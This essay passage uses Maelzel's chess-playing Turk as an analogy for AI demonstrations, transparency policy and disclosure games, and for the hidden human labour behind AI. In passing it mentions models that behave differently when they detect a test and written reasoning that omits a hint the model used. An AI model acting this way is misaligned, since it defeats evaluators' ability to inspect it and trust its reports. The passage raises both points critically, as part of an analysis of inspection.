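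The disclosure also has to suit its purpose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many proposals to make companies disclose their training data don't require the information needed to meet the proposals' goals. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book learns little from a general description of the dataset.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, are more sceptical about looking inside a system. They point out that when Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers had complete access to the system but still couldn't say precisely where the fault was. They recommend examining the people and institutions connected with a system as well as its code.

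The Turk's history supports that advice. Poe noticed that Schlumberger, who travelled with Maelzel and seemed to have no job except packing and unpacking the machines, was never in sight while the Turk played. When Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond, the chess exhibitions stopped until he recovered. People could observe both facts without looking inside the machine, and they were better evidence of a hidden player than anything visible through the open doors.

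Ananny and Crawford go too far, though, when they treat truth about such systems as something people achieve through relationships rather than uncover by looking. Either a man was sitting in the Turk or he wasn't, and opening every compartment at once in the middle of a game would have shown which.

### The argument from analogy

The case for treating AI demonstrations like Maelzel's has three premises and a conclusion:

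1. The Turk's displays persuaded people because they saw its parts and credited those parts with its behaviour.
2. Some AI demonstrations invite people to take the same step.
3. The step was unsafe with the Turk for reasons that also apply to those AI demonstrations.
4. Therefore those demonstrations deserve the same doubt.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise, which is easy to leave out. Someone who looks at a bicycle and concludes that the pedals and chain turn the back wheel makes the same inference and is right.

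The first premise is true of spectators who heard gears grating and decided that the gears moved the arm, but not of everyone. Geoghegan (2020) argues in *Orientalism and Informatics* that Kempelen presented the Turk as an illusion, a "happy deception", and that its elaborate exterior encouraged people to speculate about the trick. Windisch was one of the people who speculated, and the doors misled him only about whether the cabinet had room for a person. Both kinds of spectator assumed they had seen the whole machine, and the premise holds if it is widened to cover that assumption.

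Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. People trusted a diet app more when it gave an empty explanation, and an outline of a bird looks like a reason for the answer "bird" even when it comes from a method that doesn't use the model's weights. But the premise is limited to "some" cases. An audit with a planted secret tests the auditors, so it doesn't invite anyone to credit visible parts with anything.

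The third premise is only partly true. Spectators couldn't safely conclude that the brass machinery made the Turk's moves, because it would have looked the same if it had done nothing. The same is true of some heat maps and of written reasoning that omits a hint the model used. Spectators also couldn't stop a wheel to see whether the arm stopped. Researchers who have a network's weights can do the equivalent, but most users can't, so customers may have reason to doubt a demonstration more than a laboratory would. The man who chose what to show spectators also knew the secret and wanted to protect it, which often isn't true of AI developers.

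### Where the analogy fails

The Turk's clockwork played no part in its chess, whereas a network's weights do produce its output. But people demonstrating an AI system seldom show an audience billions of raw weights. They show a picture, a label or a paragraph of text derived from the network, and any of these can be as irrelevant to the network's answer as the clockwork was to the Turk's moves.

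Maelzel knew where the Turk's player was hidden, so people could infer the secret from his habits, such as locking one door and letting another swing. An AI developer who is unaware of a flaw will be just as open as one whose model has no flaw, so openness has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely helps distinguish the two cases. A developer's sincerity is therefore weaker evidence than Maelzel's would have been, since an honest answer from him would have settled the matter.

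Unlike Kempelen, who could have learned nothing by opening his cabinet, AI developers can learn from their own displays. Creel describes how Google researchers generated images of what a network treated as a dumbbell and found arms in them. The researchers suspected that the network's training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. They would probably not have discovered this from the network's correct answers.

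An explanation can also mislead without anyone intending to deceive, as happened with Google's accidental penalty. Kempelen designed the Turk's display to mislead, so it was dishonest as well as misleading. A misleading explanation of an AI system is a reason to distrust the explanation, but accusing the company of dishonesty requires further evidence, such as proof that it knew the explanation was unreliable and kept presenting it as reliable.

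AI systems are harder to inspect than the Turk's clockwork because they can react to being inspected. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is like the Turk's hidden player, who moved to stay out of sight when Maelzel opened the doors.

The Turk can also make people suspicious of the wrong thing. After losing the second game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the computer, and he asked to see its logs. IBM later published them, and nobody has found evidence of a hidden player in them. Ashford (2017), in *The Mechanical Turk*, calls Deep Blue a conjuring trick in one respect, because people felt they were watching a mind when the machine was searching 200 million possible moves a second. This is a fair comparison of the audiences, but Deep Blue, unlike the Turk, chose its own moves.

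Ashford also notes that Poe's argument that no machine could play chess was out of date when he wrote it. Charles Babbage was already working on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that could in principle have run a chess program. A modern sceptic who treats the Turk as evidence that machines only pretend to think would be repeating Poe's mistake with far less excuse.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it started with. People who see part of an AI system should ask what would have looked different if that part had nothing to do with the behaviour, and should suspend judgment on whether it causes the behaviour until someone has checked. Disproving one explanation also doesn't prove whichever remaining one they prefer. The analogy is no reason to think that developers are probably lying or that looking inside is useless.

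### When silence is bad news

An exhibitor's omissions can be evidence too. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can withhold any of them, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can verify what he tells her. The better she thinks the product is, the more she buys and the more he earns.

Suppose an outside laboratory has tested models from five companies, with scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know about the tests but not the results. If every company keeps quiet, customers assume each scored the average of 60, so the companies with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies is then 40, so the company with 60 has a reason to publish. The average falls to 30, and the company with 40 publishes as well. Customers can now infer that the one silent company scored 20.

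Milgrom proves the general result more directly. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full facts would:

E[quality | all the facts] ≤ E[quality | his report]

E stands for the expected value. The buyer understands the salesman's strategy, so her estimates are right on average, and both sides of the inequality have the same average over all the facts he might hold. Since one side is never larger than the other, the two must be equal in every case, except possibly cases with zero probability. The salesman's report therefore reveals everything that matters to her decision.

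Poe used a similar argument in 1836. Maelzel had every reason to say that the Turk was a pure machine if it was one, so Poe took his refusal to answer as a sign that it wasn't. The inference was sensible but weaker than Milgrom's, because Maelzel could have lied, so a "yes" from him would not have proved much.

A second version of Milgrom's model fits AI demonstrations even better. The buyer has time for only a few of the facts, so the salesman picks the most favourable ones, and she assumes the others are no better than the worst one he picked. If a company could have shown twenty examples of its AI system's inner workings and shows three, a careful reader should assume the other seventeen are no more impressive than the weakest of the three.

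These inferences work only if the audience knows that something is missing. Maelzel's spectators couldn't apply them to the doors, because they thought they had seen the whole cabinet. Milgrom also assumes that disclosure costs nothing, which isn't true when a company has legitimate secrets to protect. Suppose that publishing a score would reveal trade secrets and cost each company the equivalent of 25 points. The companies with 80 and 100 still publish. The company with 60 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 35, while customers assume that a silent company has 40. Anyone who takes silence to mean a score of 20 will now be wrong about two of the three silent companies.

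An exhibitor may also have nothing definite to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. If a quarter of tests pass, a quarter fail and half are inconclusive, silence raises the probability of a failure only from one in four to one in three. Developers who don't understand their own models must often be in this position.

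Readers of METR's redacted assessment can't tell what would count as bad news for Anthropic, since rapid progress might worry regulators but please investors. X's interests were easier to guess. It withheld its scoring weights, citing security, then published them a month after a change that its former head of product said had reduced ragebait. The timing suggests that security, though a legitimate reason, may not have been the only one.

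Real audiences tend to be less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players they were trying to influence were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and those withholding information had guessed this fairly accurately. A spectator who saw the Turk once got no feedback, and neither does someone who watches a single product launch.

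A company that knows people are counting its disclosures can also publish many that don't matter. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which scores AI developers for openness, acknowledges that they could treat the scores as a game. It also cites criticism of "transparency-washing", in which a company talks about openness to distract people from questions about its power.

### The hidden worker and the costume

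For some historians, the important fact about the Turk is that a machine got the credit for a man's work. In November 2005 Amazon gave the name Mechanical Turk to a service that divides jobs too difficult for software into small tasks. People around the world complete these tasks for as little as a penny each. Amazon called this "artificial artificial intelligence". Geoghegan compares the service's interface to the Turk's cabinet because both distract attention from the people who do the work.

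He also asks why the figure was a Turk, and argues that the costume belongs to a long tradition of setting a supposedly neutral reasoning machine beside a figure marked as different by ethnicity, sex or something else. On this reading, spectators looked past the exotic figure and found wheels and levers that suggested European rationality, so the machinery was a second costume. The reading is attractive, but there is little evidence that the robe and turban affected what people believed about the mechanism. Windisch, the Oxford Graduate, Willis and Poe argued mostly about doors, wires, magnets and hiding places.

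The reading of the Turk as concealed labour is more relevant to AI, and it weakens the contrast between dummy brass and working weights. No person sits inside a chatbot choosing its replies, as Schlumberger chose the Turk's moves. But people wrote the text the model learned from, and others rated its answers during training. Their work affected the weights, but inspecting the weights will not reveal their names, wages or working conditions. The claim that no person is inside can therefore be true of the model as it runs and still mislead people about how much human work went into it.

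The workers may need transparency more than the audience does. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how Amazon's service kept workers from sharing information about the jobs they took. In response, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, which workers used to warn one another about customers who treated them badly. Publishing the service's code would not have shown workers which customers did this.
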